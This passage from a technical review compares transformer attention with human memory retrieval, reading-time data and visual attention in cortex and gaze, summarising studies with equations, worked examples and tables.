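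Cao and colleagues did not measure attention weights. Their results suggest that GPT-4.1 combines evidence from many stored facts, but it could do so in any part of the network.

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, intervened on attention itself. They started from Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson's 1973 encoding specificity principle, according to which a cue works best if it was part of the original experience. For example, someone who studied "black" next to "train" may recall "black" better when cued with "train" than with "white", although "white" is normally the stronger association.

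Dinh and colleagues swapped keys, values or both between pairs of prompts with the same structure but different correct answers in seven language models. Swapping only the values made the models give the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Swapping both keys and values always had this effect. Swapping only the keys reduced correct answers to 30% to 40% but did not make the models switch to the other prompt's answer. Dinh and colleagues compare this to a person failing to retrieve a memory that is still there.

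These results confirm that keys help a network find information and values carry it, but this largely follows from the attention equation. They don't test encoding specificity, which would require changing the cue between study and retrieval while keeping the memory the same. In a second experiment, the team removed the keys of important words from book passages that the models could recite. In most of the models, this impaired recitation more than removing the keys of random words, so the important words act as cues. The paper compares neither result with data from people.

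### From an equation to a brain

A sceptic can accept the algebra and still object that it shows what a memory system could compute, not what the brain computes. Gershman and colleagues' own review cites a theorem that shows how little an equivalence can prove. Any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a key-value memory that stores every training input as a key and every error as a value. The two versions always produce the same output, but the ordinary layer stores only a table of connection strengths, with no list of past inputs and errors.

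The objection is right about mechanism, but the equivalences are still useful because they connect transformer attention to theories that human experiments already support. If people retrieve memories by weighted similarity, as MINERVA 2 and the contextual maintenance and retrieval model assume, they do something closely related to transformer attention. No comparable body of evidence supports a query-key-value account of selective attention. Transformer attention is therefore a better model of human memory than of human attention, at least for how a cue retrieves stored information. It is much less useful for explaining how people store memories or why they forget them.

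The evidence supports similarity-based models in general more than it supports transformer attention in particular. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine and the contextual maintenance and retrieval model both come from research on brains and behaviour, and neither uses softmax in the steps that resemble attention.

That difference matters for a brain because, without softmax, a network can add all its memories together in one set of connections. Passing a cue through those connections returns the sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the cue, without comparing the cue with each memory separately. With the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the cue (0.8, 0.2), the result is 0.8 times the first value plus 0.2 times the second. Softmax rules out this shortcut because each weight depends on the scores of all the other memories. The circuit that Whittington and colleagues adopt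 for their transformer needs a separate neuron for every memory it stores.

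## Do a network's attention weights predict how people read?

Readers often have to connect a word with one that came much earlier, such as a verb with its subject. Many psychologists think this requires retrieving the earlier word from memory. If transformer attention resembles that retrieval, a network's attention weights should help predict which words slow readers down.

### Finding the subject of a verb

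Most of the research starts from cue-based retrieval, a theory that Julie Van Dyke and Richard Lewis applied to sentence comprehension in 2003. It assumes that people can focus on only a few items at a time, perhaps one to three, and must retrieve anything else from memory. The current word provides cues, which are features that the needed item should have. Readers compare these cues with all stored items at once and retrieve the best match. Other items that share some of the features cause interference, which can slow retrieval or make readers retrieve the wrong item.

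Van Dyke tested this in 2002 with sentences that Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, use as their example. Each begins "The worker was surprised that" and continues in one of two ways:

- "the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse was complaining"
- "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining"

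At "was complaining", the reader needs a noun that is a subject and can complain. "Resident" matches both cues. "Warehouse" matches neither in the first sentence, but it matches one in the second, where it is the subject of "was dangerous". People read "was complaining" more slowly in the second sentence. Distance can't explain this, because seven words separate "resident" from the verb in both. But the second sentence has an extra clause, and that added complexity could cause some of the difference.

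A competing noun can also make people read faster. In "The key to the cabinet are on the table", readers slow down at "are" because the subject, "key", is singular. They slow down less if "cabinet" becomes "cabinets", an effect called agreement attraction. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing*, favour the explanation that readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake and so miss the error.

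### Diffuse attention as a sign of interference

Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis connected this theory to transformers in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (2021). A query resembles a set of cues, the keys resemble the features of stored items, and the attention weights depend on how well the query matches the keys. Earlier computer models of cue-based retrieval used a few features that researchers picked by hand, such as "subject" or "plural". GPT-2, the language model that Ryu and Lewis studied, learned its features by predicting the next word.

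They examined an attention head in which verbs tend to give most of their weight to their subjects, and treated weight spread over several words as a sign of interference. They measured the spread with attention entropy, which is zero when one token has all the weight and highest when every token has the same weight. Attention at the verb was more diffuse when a distractor noun matched the verb in number, as cue-based retrieval predicts.

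Entropy also tends to rise as a text gets longer, simply because there are more tokens to share the weight. Equal weights on 4 tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, and equal weights on 16 give 4 bits. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, therefore divide by the highest possible value:

normalised attention entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

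Here n is the number of earlier tokens and pᵢ is the attention weight on token i. Oh and Schuler leave out the current token's weight on itself and rescale the others to add up to 1. With three earlier tokens, log₂ n is about 1.58, and the measure works like this:

| Attention weights | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.86 |
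| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 | 1 |

The second row uses the unrounded weights from the worked example of the attention formula. In the third row, two tokens match the query equally well, as two nouns might if either could be the subject.

The measure does not depend on which token gets the weight. A head that gives 0.67 to "resident" and 0.24 to "warehouse" has the same entropy as one with the two weights swapped, although the second has mostly retrieved the wrong noun.

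Higher entropy does not always go with slower reading, either. In a conference talk, *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, Ryu and Lewis (2022) analysed sentences from earlier experiments, such as "The slogan on the posters were designed by". In both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the subject head's attention was more diffuse, and so higher in entropy, when the distractor matched the verb, as cue-based retrieval predicts. But in human experiments, a matching distractor has no reliable effect on reading speed in grammatical sentences and reliably speeds up reading in ungrammatical ones, so in the ungrammatical sentences higher entropy goes with faster reading.

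Ryu and Lewis attribute the speed-up to surprisal instead. GPT-2's surprisal at the ungrammatical verb was about 3 bits lower with a matching distractor, so the model gave the verb about eight times the probability. People's mistakes in GPT-2's training text could explain part of this difference. Ryu and Lewis estimate that such mistakes are about twice as common with a matching distractor, which would account for only about 1 of the 3 bits.

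Relative clauses provide better evidence for entropy. People find "the reporter who the senator attacked" harder than "the reporter who attacked the senator", and much of the extra difficulty comes at "attacked". In the harder clause, GPT-2's surprisal is higher at the start of "the senator" but about the same at the verb, while entropy across the model's attention heads is higher at the verb.

Ryu and Lewis published a fuller account, *Memory for prediction: A Transformer-based theory of sentence processing*, in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in December 2025. In an earlier talk, they described transformers as cue-based memory systems "adapted for prediction". They aimed to unite two explanations of why a word is hard to read: that it is unexpected, or that it requires a difficult retrieval. They also speculated that diffuse attention might slow people down by triggering a signal that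 delays eye movements or key presses, which gives memory time to resolve the interference. They acknowledge that a transformer has no such process.

Other researchers are adding prediction to cue-based retrieval without using a transformer. The abstract of a July 2026 talk (MathPsych, 2026) describes a model in which expectations activate items in memory before the reader needs them. The abstract reports strong evidence for this model over cue-based retrieval alone, both in languages that put the verb at the end and in languages that put it in the middle. If that is right, transformer attention would leave out part of how people connect words even if it matched cue-based retrieval perfectly.

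### Tests on whole stories

Experimenters write sentences like Van Dyke's to cause interference, so a measure that works on them might not work on ordinary text. Oh and Schuler ran the first broad test on natural text that found a robust effect. They used the Natural Stories Corpus, which contains self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, 10,245 words in all. In self-paced reading, people press a key to see each new word.

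Oh and Schuler first predicted the reading times from each word's length, position, frequency and GPT-2 surprisal. They then added attention entropy to see whether the predictions improved. They calculated it for every head in GPT-2's top layer and summed the results, so they did not have to search for a head that specialises in subjects.

Some versions of the measure also used adjusted attention weights. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing to the output if its value vector is close to zero. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects for this. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 then counts for less than one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1.

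The team used a quarter of the data to compare these versions and several measures of how much the weights change from one word to the next. They then tested the best entropy measure and the best change measure on another quarter. Reading times rose by 6.87 milliseconds for each standard deviation of entropy, compared with 2.56 for surprisal. The change measure had an effect of 6.59 milliseconds, but it added nothing significant once the regression included entropy.

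Entropy had no significant effect in a second dataset of eye movements from 10 people reading newspaper editorials. The change measure had a significant effect, but it was only 1.05 milliseconds. Oh and Schuler suggest that self-paced reading and eye movements may reflect different things. People may rely less on memory in normal reading because they can look back at earlier words, which they can't do in self-paced reading. The result could also mean that the entropy effect does not generalize well beyond one task and one set of stories.

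The held-out quarter of the data is not fully independent of the rest, because both contain the same stories. If the measure happened to fit these particular words by chance, it would fit them in the held-out quarter too.

Tokenization could also account for some of the effect. GPT-2 splits some words into several tokens, and Oh and Schuler add up the entropy of a word's tokens. A three-token word can therefore score about three times as high as a one-token word, even if attention is no more diffuse. The regression includes the word's length and frequency but not its number of tokens.

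Yoshida and colleagues used the same stories to study what readers hold in memory. An ordinary transformer attends to individual tokens, but linguists have long argued that people group words into phrases. They therefore compared an ordinary transformer with a Transformer Grammar, which produces a sentence together with brackets that mark its phrases. When a phrase such as "the blue bird" ends, the network combines it into one vector. The next word, "sings", can attend to that vector but no longer to "blue" or "bird".

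Both networks had 252 million parameters, and the team trained each three times on the same newspaper text. They gave the Transformer Grammar the correct structure of every sentence, but automatically generated structures produced similar results. After exclusions, the analysis covered 724,883 reading times from 180 people. The regression already included word length, position, the frequency of words and short phrases, surprisal from both networks, and the number of items a reader would have to keep in memory.

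| Entropy of attention over | Gain in log-likelihood | Effect at the current word | Effect carried over from the previous word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic structures | 96.3 | 2.91 ms | 0.66 ms |
| Words | 35.2 | 1.77 ms | 0.29 ms |

Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the regression gives to the observed reading times, so a larger gain means a better fit. The effects are in milliseconds per standard deviation of entropy. The carried-over effect for words was significant in only one of the three training runs, while the other three effects in the table were significant in all three runs.

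These effects are small. The average reading time was 335 milliseconds, so a one-standard-deviation difference in entropy is associated with a change in reading time of 0.9% for syntactic structures and 0.5% for words. Averaged over all the data, a gain of 96.3 makes each reading time only about 0.013% more probable. But difficult retrievals probably occur at a minority of words, so an average over every word may hide larger effects at a few of them.

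The gains may also look more certain than they are. The regression accounts for differences between readers and between stories, but not between individual words. Each word can contribute up to 180 reading times, so if something else about a word makes it slow to read, the regression counts that one effect many times.

For ordinary transformers, the effect was 6.87 milliseconds in Oh and Schuler's analysis and 1.77 milliseconds in Yoshida and colleagues', although the readers and stories were largely the same. The two studies used different networks and regressions, and Yoshida and colleagues trained their networks on single sentences. The effect is positive in both studies, but its size depends on choices that the attention equation does not specify.

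### Phrases, words and distance

The advantage of syntactic structures is more certain than the size of either effect, because the two networks used the same training text and word pieces. The two measures together also predicted reading times better than either one alone. Entropy over syntactic structures did better at several kinds of verb, while entropy over words did better at possessive pronouns such as "her".

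Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people have two kinds of memory for a sentence, one for its structure and one for its words, and that something like attention retrieves from both. That would explain the results, but so would a single memory that each measure captures imperfectly.

Their own example poses a difficulty for a memory made only of completed phrases. When the Transformer Grammar reaches "was complaining", it has already combined "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" into one vector. It cannot attend to "warehouse" separately, so the noun can interfere only through its effect on that vector. Yoshida and colleagues tested a version that keeps the brackets but does not combine the phrases. Its average gain was slightly lower, 86.3 compared with 96.1 in the same analysis, but the results varied so much between training runs that this is weak evidence for combining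 phrases.

They also checked whether distance could explain the effect of entropy. Some theories hold that memories of earlier words fade, which makes distant words harder to retrieve. When the team added a measure of how far each word is from the phrases it combines with, the effect of entropy barely changed, at 2.93 milliseconds, and distance had a separate effect of 0.32 milliseconds. The entropy effect is therefore unlikely to come only from distance, although a different measure of fading might explain more.

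Yoshida, Sugimoto and Oseki (2025), in *Investigating Psychometric Predictive Power of Syntactic Attention*, found that a similar combination of attention and syntax also helps predict eye movements. In data from 12 people reading single sentences, surprisal from a network with attention over syntactic structures predicted reading times better than surprisal from an ordinary transformer or from a recurrent network that also used syntax. Each network had about 16.6 million parameters. But surprisal depends on the whole network, so this does not show that the attention weights correspond to what readers retrieve from memory.

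### One retrieval at a time

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. If each head performs a retrieval, the model makes 144 retrievals at every word, whereas cue-based retrieval theory usually allows one or two. Entropy summed over many heads therefore has no obvious counterpart in the theory.

Timkey and Linzen built a recurrent network that is closer to the theory because it has a single attention head and so performs one retrieval per word. They chose a simple recurrent design that is poor at carrying information over long distances, which forces the network to rely on attention. They trained 15 copies on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. At a verb, the head gave its largest weight to the subject much more often than expected by chance, although they had not explicitly trained it to do so.

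They then compared the network with people's judgments in an experiment by Anna Laurinavichyute and Titus von der Malsburg. Participants memorised a verb, such as "cuts", then saw the start of a sentence, such as "The drawer with the knife really", and judged whether the verb was a plausible continuation. Drawers don't cut things, but people accepted "cuts" more often when the sentence contained "knife" than when it contained "handle". They made similar mistakes when the second noun matched the verb only in number. When it matched in both meaning and number, the two effects added up.

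To predict these judgments, Timkey and Linzen used the subject's share of the attention that went to the two nouns. If the subject, "drawer", gets a weight of 0.3 and "knife" gets 0.2, the share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, and the predicted chance of rejecting the verb is 60%. Unlike entropy, this measure depends on which noun gets the weight, so it can represent retrieving the wrong noun.

The network reproduced both kinds of mistake and the way they add up, but it predicted their size much less accurately. With no misleading noun, people rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time, while the network predicted 53% to 56%. Meaning also had a weaker effect than number in the network's attention, whereas people showed no difference. Surprisal from the same network matched people better on this point. The experiment did not measure reading times, so it supports attention as a model of which noun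 people retrieve, but not of how long retrieval takes.

Timkey and Linzen also tested heads in GPT-2 that Ryu and Lewis had linked to syntax. Grammatical number caused errors in one head and meaning caused errors in another, but neither head was affected by both. A researcher who looked at only one of them would reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) links attention to behaviour by measuring the attention from a verb to each competing noun in models like BERT. These models can use words on both sides of the verb, including words a reader has not reached yet. Even if any of these measures predicts behaviour well, researchers must change the attention weights to find out whether a head affects its network's output.

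### Giving attention a limited memory

Researchers can also test the comparison by restricting transformer attention in ways that resemble the limits of human memory. If the restriction is realistic, the network should predict reading times better. Several studies between 2022 and 2025 reported better predictions when attention favoured recent words or could reach only a few of them.

Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, published a much broader comparison in August. They tested four types of limit, two based on distance and two on content:

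- **A distance penalty** lowers each attention score in proportion to how far back the word is. Suppose two nouns match a verb equally well, but one is 2 words back and the other 6. A penalty of 0.5 per word changes their shares from 50% each to 88% and 12%.
- **A fixed window** lets each layer attend to only the most recent tokens. Bu and colleagues tried windows of 2, 3 and 5.
- **A forgetting gate** gives each word a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the influence of everything before it. A word with a value of 0.5 halves that influence, while a word with 0.99 hardly changes it.
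- **Stick-breaking attention** works backwards from the current word, and each earlier word takes a fraction of the attention that remains. A word that takes half of what is left gets 0.4 if a closer word has taken 0.2, but only 0.05 if the closer word has taken 0.9.

The team trained small transformers in six settings, combining two or four layers with 10 million, 100 million or 2 billion training tokens. They tested whether surprisal from each network predicted reading times in six English datasets, three with self-paced reading and three with eye-tracking.

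None of the limits on attention significantly improved the predictions in any of the six settings, and fixed windows made them significantly worse in all six. The distance penalty did better than ordinary attention in two settings, both with four layers, and worse in the other four. A content-based limit ranked first in five settings, and the forgetting gate did better than the distance penalty in all six, but these differences were not significant.

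Bu and colleagues see this as tentative support for interference over fading. The forgetting gate tests that idea imperfectly, because the number it gives a word depends on that word alone. In cue-based retrieval, "warehouse" interferes because it resembles the word the reader needs to retrieve at the verb, and it might not interfere at a different verb. Stick-breaking attention is closer to the theory, since a word blocks earlier ones only to the extent that it matches the current query. It beat the distance penalty in four of six settings.

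Some psychologists think that children learn grammar well partly because their memory is limited at first. Bu and colleagues imitated this by gradually relaxing the distance penalty or the forgetting gate during training. The network with the relaxed forgetting gate did better on a grammar test than any network with a constant limit, but neither relaxed network predicted reading times better than its constant version. Similarly, *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* reports that transformers with a fading memory learned language better than those without, but their surprisal predicted reading times less well.

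All these comparisons use surprisal, so a limit on attention can change the result by making a network better or worse at predicting words, whether or not the limit resembles human memory. Among Bu and colleagues' small networks, those that predicted text better also fitted reading times better, with a correlation of 0.92. Large models may instead predict text too well. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current language models predict upcoming words much better than readers can, partly because the models have a stronger short-term memory. A limit could therefore worsen a small network's fit to reading times by making its predictions too poor, and improve a large network's fit by bringing its predictions closer to those of readers. A fairer test would compare networks that predict text equally well but differ in how their attention is limited.

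## Do vision networks attend as people and visual cortex do?

Neuroscientists have studied selective attention most closely in vision, and they have summarized decades of recordings in a short equation. Researchers can therefore compare transformer attention with a calculation the cortex may perform, as well as with where people look and how they behave.

### Gain and division in visual cortex

In the standard account, attention first multiplies the input to some neurons, which changes how strongly they respond but not what they respond to (gain modulation). The cortex then divides each neuron's response by the activity of a pool of other neurons (divisive normalization).

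Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, write this as

R(x, θ) = A(x, θ) E(x, θ) / [S(x, θ) + σ]

Each neuron has a receptive field centred on x and a preferred orientation θ. E is the drive the neuron gets from the stimulus, and σ is a constant. A is the attention field, which is 1 where attention has no effect and more than 1 where it boosts the drive. S is the suppressive drive, a weighted average of A × E over neurons with nearby receptive fields and a broad range of preferred orientations. The neuron fires in proportion to how far R exceeds a threshold.

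Suppose a neuron prefers red, and a red bar and a green bar both lie in its receptive field. Each bar gives a drive of 10 to the neurons that prefer it and none to the others. S is the unweighted average of the two drives, σ is 1, and attention doubles the drive from the attended bar.

| What the animal sees and attends to | Drive from red | Drive from green | S | Response of the red neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
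| Red bar alone, attention elsewhere | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Both bars, attention elsewhere | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Both bars, attention on red | 20 | 10 | 15 | 1.25 |
| Both bars, attention on green | 10 | 20 | 15 | 0.63 |

The neuron responds twice as strongly when the animal attends to the red bar as when it attends to the green one. Moran and Desimone found this pattern in V4, and the model produces it without shrinking any receptive field.

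The model also explains why laboratories had disagreed about what attention does to a single stimulus. If the stimulus is small and the attention field is wide, attention multiplies everything by the same gain γ, and the response to a stimulus of contrast c becomes

r(c) = α c / (c + σ/γ)

where α is the largest possible response. With α = 100, σ = 20 and γ = 2, attention raises the response from 33 to 50 at a contrast of 10, but only from 80 to 89 at a contrast of 80. It acts as if the stimulus had more contrast, and has little effect on one that already has plenty. If the stimulus is large and the attention field narrow, attention boosts the centre of the stimulus but not the surroundings that suppress the neuron, so the response rises even at the highest contrasts.

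Two studies of V4 had found these different patterns. In the first, which used small stimuli, attention had only modest effects at high contrast. In the second, which used stimuli that filled the receptive field, attention raised firing by about 80% at low contrasts and about 20% at high ones. This difference in stimulus size fits the model. But nobody had measured how widely the monkeys were attending, so Reynolds and Heeger adjusted the size of the attention field to get the right curves. They call for experiments that control how widely the animals attend.

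*A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* (Lee and Maunsell, 2009), published a month later, presented a similar model in which attention works only through normalization. The model also accounted for recordings that measured normalization and the effect of attention separately in the same neurons. Researchers have since applied versions of the equation to people's judgments of moving patterns (*hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression*) and to neurons that respond to sound (*Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields*).

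### How close is this to softmax?

Softmax also divides each item by a total. The resemblance becomes exact if the model loses its constant and its threshold, and every neuron shares one pool that adds up all the drives:

Rᵢ = AᵢEᵢ / Σⱼ AⱼEⱼ = softmax(log Aᵢ + log Eᵢ)

The second step holds because e^(log A + log E) = A × E, so doubling a neuron's drive is the same as adding log 2, or about 0.69, to an attention score. With attention on the red bar, red gets 20/30 of the total and green gets 10/30.

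The parts left out matter, however:

| | Normalization model | Transformer attention |
|---|---|---|
| What favours an item | An attention field that the researcher sets | A match between query and key |
| What it competes with | A pool centred on each neuron | Every token the query can reach |
| Constant in the denominator | σ | None |
| Result | The neurons' firing rates | An average of separate values |

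The constant σ, which softmax lacks, has the clearest consequences. Adding the same number to every softmax score is equivalent to multiplying every drive by the same gain, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Without σ, the wide attention field in the example above would therefore have no effect at any contrast, whereas real neurons respond more. Softmax weights also sum to one even when nothing matches well, while neurons mostly stay quiet when the screen is nearly blank.

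Even the division is weak evidence that brains and transformers share a mechanism for attention. Neuroscientists introduced normalization in the early 1990s to explain how one stimulus suppresses the response to another in the striate cortex, without reference to attention. Reynolds and Heeger suggest that evolution later used the same circuits for selection. The normalization model also has no equivalent of the step specific to transformer attention, the comparison of queries with keys. It takes the attention field as given, much as the transformer equation takes the query as given. Separate proposals describe cortical circuits that could make the comparison.

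### Where people look

Vision transformers use patches of an image as tokens. Many add a class token, which gathers information from all the patches. The class token's attention weights form a map of the image, which researchers can compare with a record of where people looked.

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) compared attention in vision transformers and people using video in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*. Their main data came from 104 people, including children and autistic participants, who watched 77 seconds of film and television clips. The team trained 36 transformers with 4, 8 or 12 layers on the same 1.28 million photographs. Half learned to name the object in each photograph. The other half learned without labels through DINO, a method in which two copies of a network receive different crops of a photograph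 and one learns to match the other's output.

The team treated the peak of each head's attention map as its gaze position and measured how far that point typically was from a person's gaze over the whole video. They used these distances to place people and heads in a common space and calculated how far each was from the centre of the human group. Typically developing adults were closest to the centre. The 12-layer DINO networks were the only other group whose distances did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons). Networks trained with labels were much further away.

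This does not show that the two are equal, because a non-significant difference can still be real and the comparison used only the best five of each network's heads. But choosing the best heads probably did not create the whole result. In a second dataset, with 63 adults and 200 videos, the heads that had been close to human gaze were mostly close again when the videos were dramas with human actors.

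In the middle-to-late layers that best matched people, 24 of the 144 attention heads concentrated on faces, 92 spread over whole figures with sharp outlines, and 28 covered the background. The face heads matched human gaze best, but their attention fell on faces a median of 92% of the time, compared with 65% for typical adults, and on mouths nearly three times as much as adults' gaze did.

The match was worse for cartoons and worse still for nature films. It also failed during a six-second conversation between two boys. Adults switched between the boys four times, almost in unison, while the face heads stayed mainly on the boy on the right. The networks processed each frame separately, so they had no information about the head and mouth movements that help people follow a conversation.

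A preference for prominent faces could explain much of the agreement. Yamamoto and colleagues estimate that nearly half of the training photographs contained a human or animal face, which may be why the networks learned to find them. The contrast between the two training methods is more informative, because both kinds of network used the same attention equation but only one kind attended to the places where people look. The equation alone therefore does not produce human-like gaze. It isn't necessary either, because convolutional networks trained directly on gaze data also appeared to match the adults.

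### Describing a picture

People look at different things depending on what they want to know. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tested this with 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. Twenty-seven participants said what someone in the picture was paying attention to (the Social task), and 22 others described the scene (the Describe task).

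The team trained four networks to write captions for the same tasks. Each had an image encoder, either convolutional or a vision transformer, and a caption decoder, either recurrent or a transformer. The recurrent decoders used Bahdanau's original attention instead of the transformer's dot products. For the transformer decoders, the team chose the attention head that best matched human gaze on one set of images and tested it on different images.

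For each image, the team ranked locations by how much attention they received and correlated the network's ranking with each person's. The ceiling was the average correlation between two people, 0.272 in the Social task and 0.248 in the Describe task. The table gives scores as percentages of this ceiling, before and after correcting for people's tendency to look near the centre.

| Source of the map | Social | Describe | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
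|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, recurrent decoder | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| Transformer encoder, recurrent decoder | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer decoder | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| Transformer encoder, transformer decoder | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D, a large pretrained model | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |
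| Average human gaze on the other 199 pictures | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |

Scores near 90% are less impressive than they sound, because a map that didn't depend on the picture scored 94% in the Describe task, and a map that simply marked the people scored higher than all four trained networks in the Social task. The ceiling on the correlation is also low, because people's maps differ. If each person's map were a shared pattern plus independent individual differences, a perfect map of the shared pattern would correlate with each person's map at roughly √0.272 = 0.52. The best network's correlation was 0.24, less than half of that.

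The recurrent decoders ranked locations more like people did, but they spread their weights almost evenly over all 196 patches of the image. Human gaze covered the equivalent of 18 patches in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task, and the transformer decoders concentrated on about 91 to 148. A ranking doesn't measure how concentrated attention is, since a patch with 0.52% of the weight still outranks one with 0.51%. The transformer decoders' maps changed more between tasks than people's did, and the recurrent decoders' maps changed less.

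Christian and colleagues conclude that the type of decoder matters more than the type of encoder for matching gaze, but they acknowledge that the decoders also differed in size and depth. Molmo, a transformer, did better than all four small networks once the central tendency was removed, which is a further reason for caution. As in the video study, training may matter more than the form of the attention equation.

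### Attention without eye movements

All these scores concern overt attention. People move their eyes to see detail, while a vision transformer receives every patch at the same resolution. People also explore a picture before they know what is in it, so some of their fixations land on things they then ignore. Covert attention, which Posner's volunteers and the recorded monkeys used, involves no eye movements. A network could therefore match human gaze perfectly without showing anything like the gain changes in V4, or the reverse.

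Christian and colleagues also used their networks' attention maps to predict fMRI responses from eight people. Each person had looked at the centre of about 1,000 photographs while judging whether they had seen each one before. The team expected the best predictions in parietal cortex, which researchers associate with a map of which locations matter. Predictions were worst there and better in areas that process what is in the image. Prediction accuracy depended on the type of encoder but not the type of decoder, the opposite of the gaze result.

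The people in the scanner were doing a different task from the networks, which may explain the weak result in parietal cortex. But the better predictions elsewhere may not reflect attention, because a map that follows objects or edges also predicts visual responses. In early visual cortex, Molmo's maps accounted for 13.5% of the variation that any model could explain, compared with 17.7% for a simple formula that marks statistically unusual parts of an image.

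A comparison with mice has the same difficulty. Jalil, Qazi and Iqbal (2026), in *Neural Attention Maps Alignment in Vision Transformers and Mammalian Visual Cortex*, found a significant correspondence between the self-attention maps of Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, and activity in mouse visual cortex. They also found one for convolutional maps, so the correspondence is not specific to attention.

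### Grouping or attention?

Some vision scientists think researchers should not be looking for selective attention in these networks at all. In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue that self-attention is a form of relaxation labelling, an older computer vision technique in which each part of an image adjusts its interpretation to fit those of related parts. When a patch takes on an average of other patches' values, weighted mostly towards those that resemble it, similar patches become more alike. A visual system might group parts that belong together in this way, but the process does not select one group over another.

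They add that vision transformers lack the feedback that human attention relies on. They tested their argument by showing displays of simple figures to a family of vision transformers, and found that self-attention grouped the figures by features such as colour. When a display contained one odd item, which people notice at once, the networks generally gave more weight to the ordinary items or to the background.

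Yamamoto and colleagues dispute the second result. In their DINO networks, the face heads picked out an item with an odd colour, size, shape or orientation, and a square that differed from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching. They point out that Mehrani and Tsotsos tested networks trained with labels. Their own evidence comes from only five displays, but it shows that the equation does not by itself prevent a network from picking out the odd item, as did the earlier example of a red shape among black ones.

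The claim about similarity needs a qualification as well. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, examined the learned matrices that produce queries and keys. Leaving out the scaling, the score between tokens xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M combines the two matrices. Any such M can be split into parts, giving

score = Σₙ sₙ (uₙ · xᵢ)(vₙ · xⱼ)

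Each part n pairs a feature uₙ of the token that sends the query with a feature vₙ of the token that receives it, with strength sₙ. If uₙ and vₙ are the same, tokens that share the feature attend to each other, which is grouping. If they differ, a token can attend to something unlike itself, as when a patch of a fish attends to a patch of water. In many vision transformers, the early layers favoured similar tokens and the later layers shifted towards dissimilar ones, so grouping describes the early layers better than the whole network.

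Grouping and attention are also less separate in people than the title suggests. One theory of object-based attention holds that attention starts at one point on an object and spreads through the rest, and that this spread groups the object's parts. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by asking people to keep their eyes on the centre of a photograph and judge whether two dots lay on the same object. In their model, attention spreads step by step from one dot to patches whose features are similar according to a vision transformer. The model predicts that people will respond more slowly when attention needs more steps to reach the other dot.

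Adeli and colleagues found that models built on self-supervised transformers predicted the pattern of people's reaction times better than models built on convolutional networks, even though the transformers had not been trained on the task. People kept their gaze still, so this is evidence about covert attention, which the gaze studies cannot provide. But it supports the transformer's features more than its attention operation, because Adeli and colleagues added the gradual spreading of attention themselves. A transformer layer has nothing like this spreading, since every patch can draw on every other in one step.

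### Networks with feedback

Other researchers, such as Salehi and colleagues, build the feedback into the network. Their model of the visual system has two pathways. One extracts features from the image, stage by stage. The other runs back from the last stage to the first and combines those features with information about the task to produce an attention map for each stage. The network then processes the image again, multiplying the features at each stage by the map from the previous pass. It also rescales activity within each layer to approximate divisive normalization.

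This arrangement resembles Reynolds and Heeger's model, with one important addition: the network computes its own attention field. It contains no queries or keys.

Salehi and colleagues trained versions of the network to classify and outline objects, often with cues, and then compared them with findings from people and monkeys:

| Effect | In the network | In people or monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection at a cued place | Contrast needed fell from 0.25 after a misleading cue to 0.21 after a correct one | People also detect fainter patterns at a cued place |
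| Higher apparent contrast | A cued patch of 0.09 seemed equal to an uncued one of 0.10 | People judge cued patches in the same way |
| Perceptual load | Smallest rotation it could reliably detect rose from 7.9° with no distractors to 10.0° with seven | People notice less when a task is more demanding |
| Stronger response to an attended curve | Median modulation index of 0.43 | 0.27 in the striate cortex of macaques |
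| Higher gain, same tuning | Responses grew without a significant change in preferred orientation or tuning width | V4 neurons do the same |

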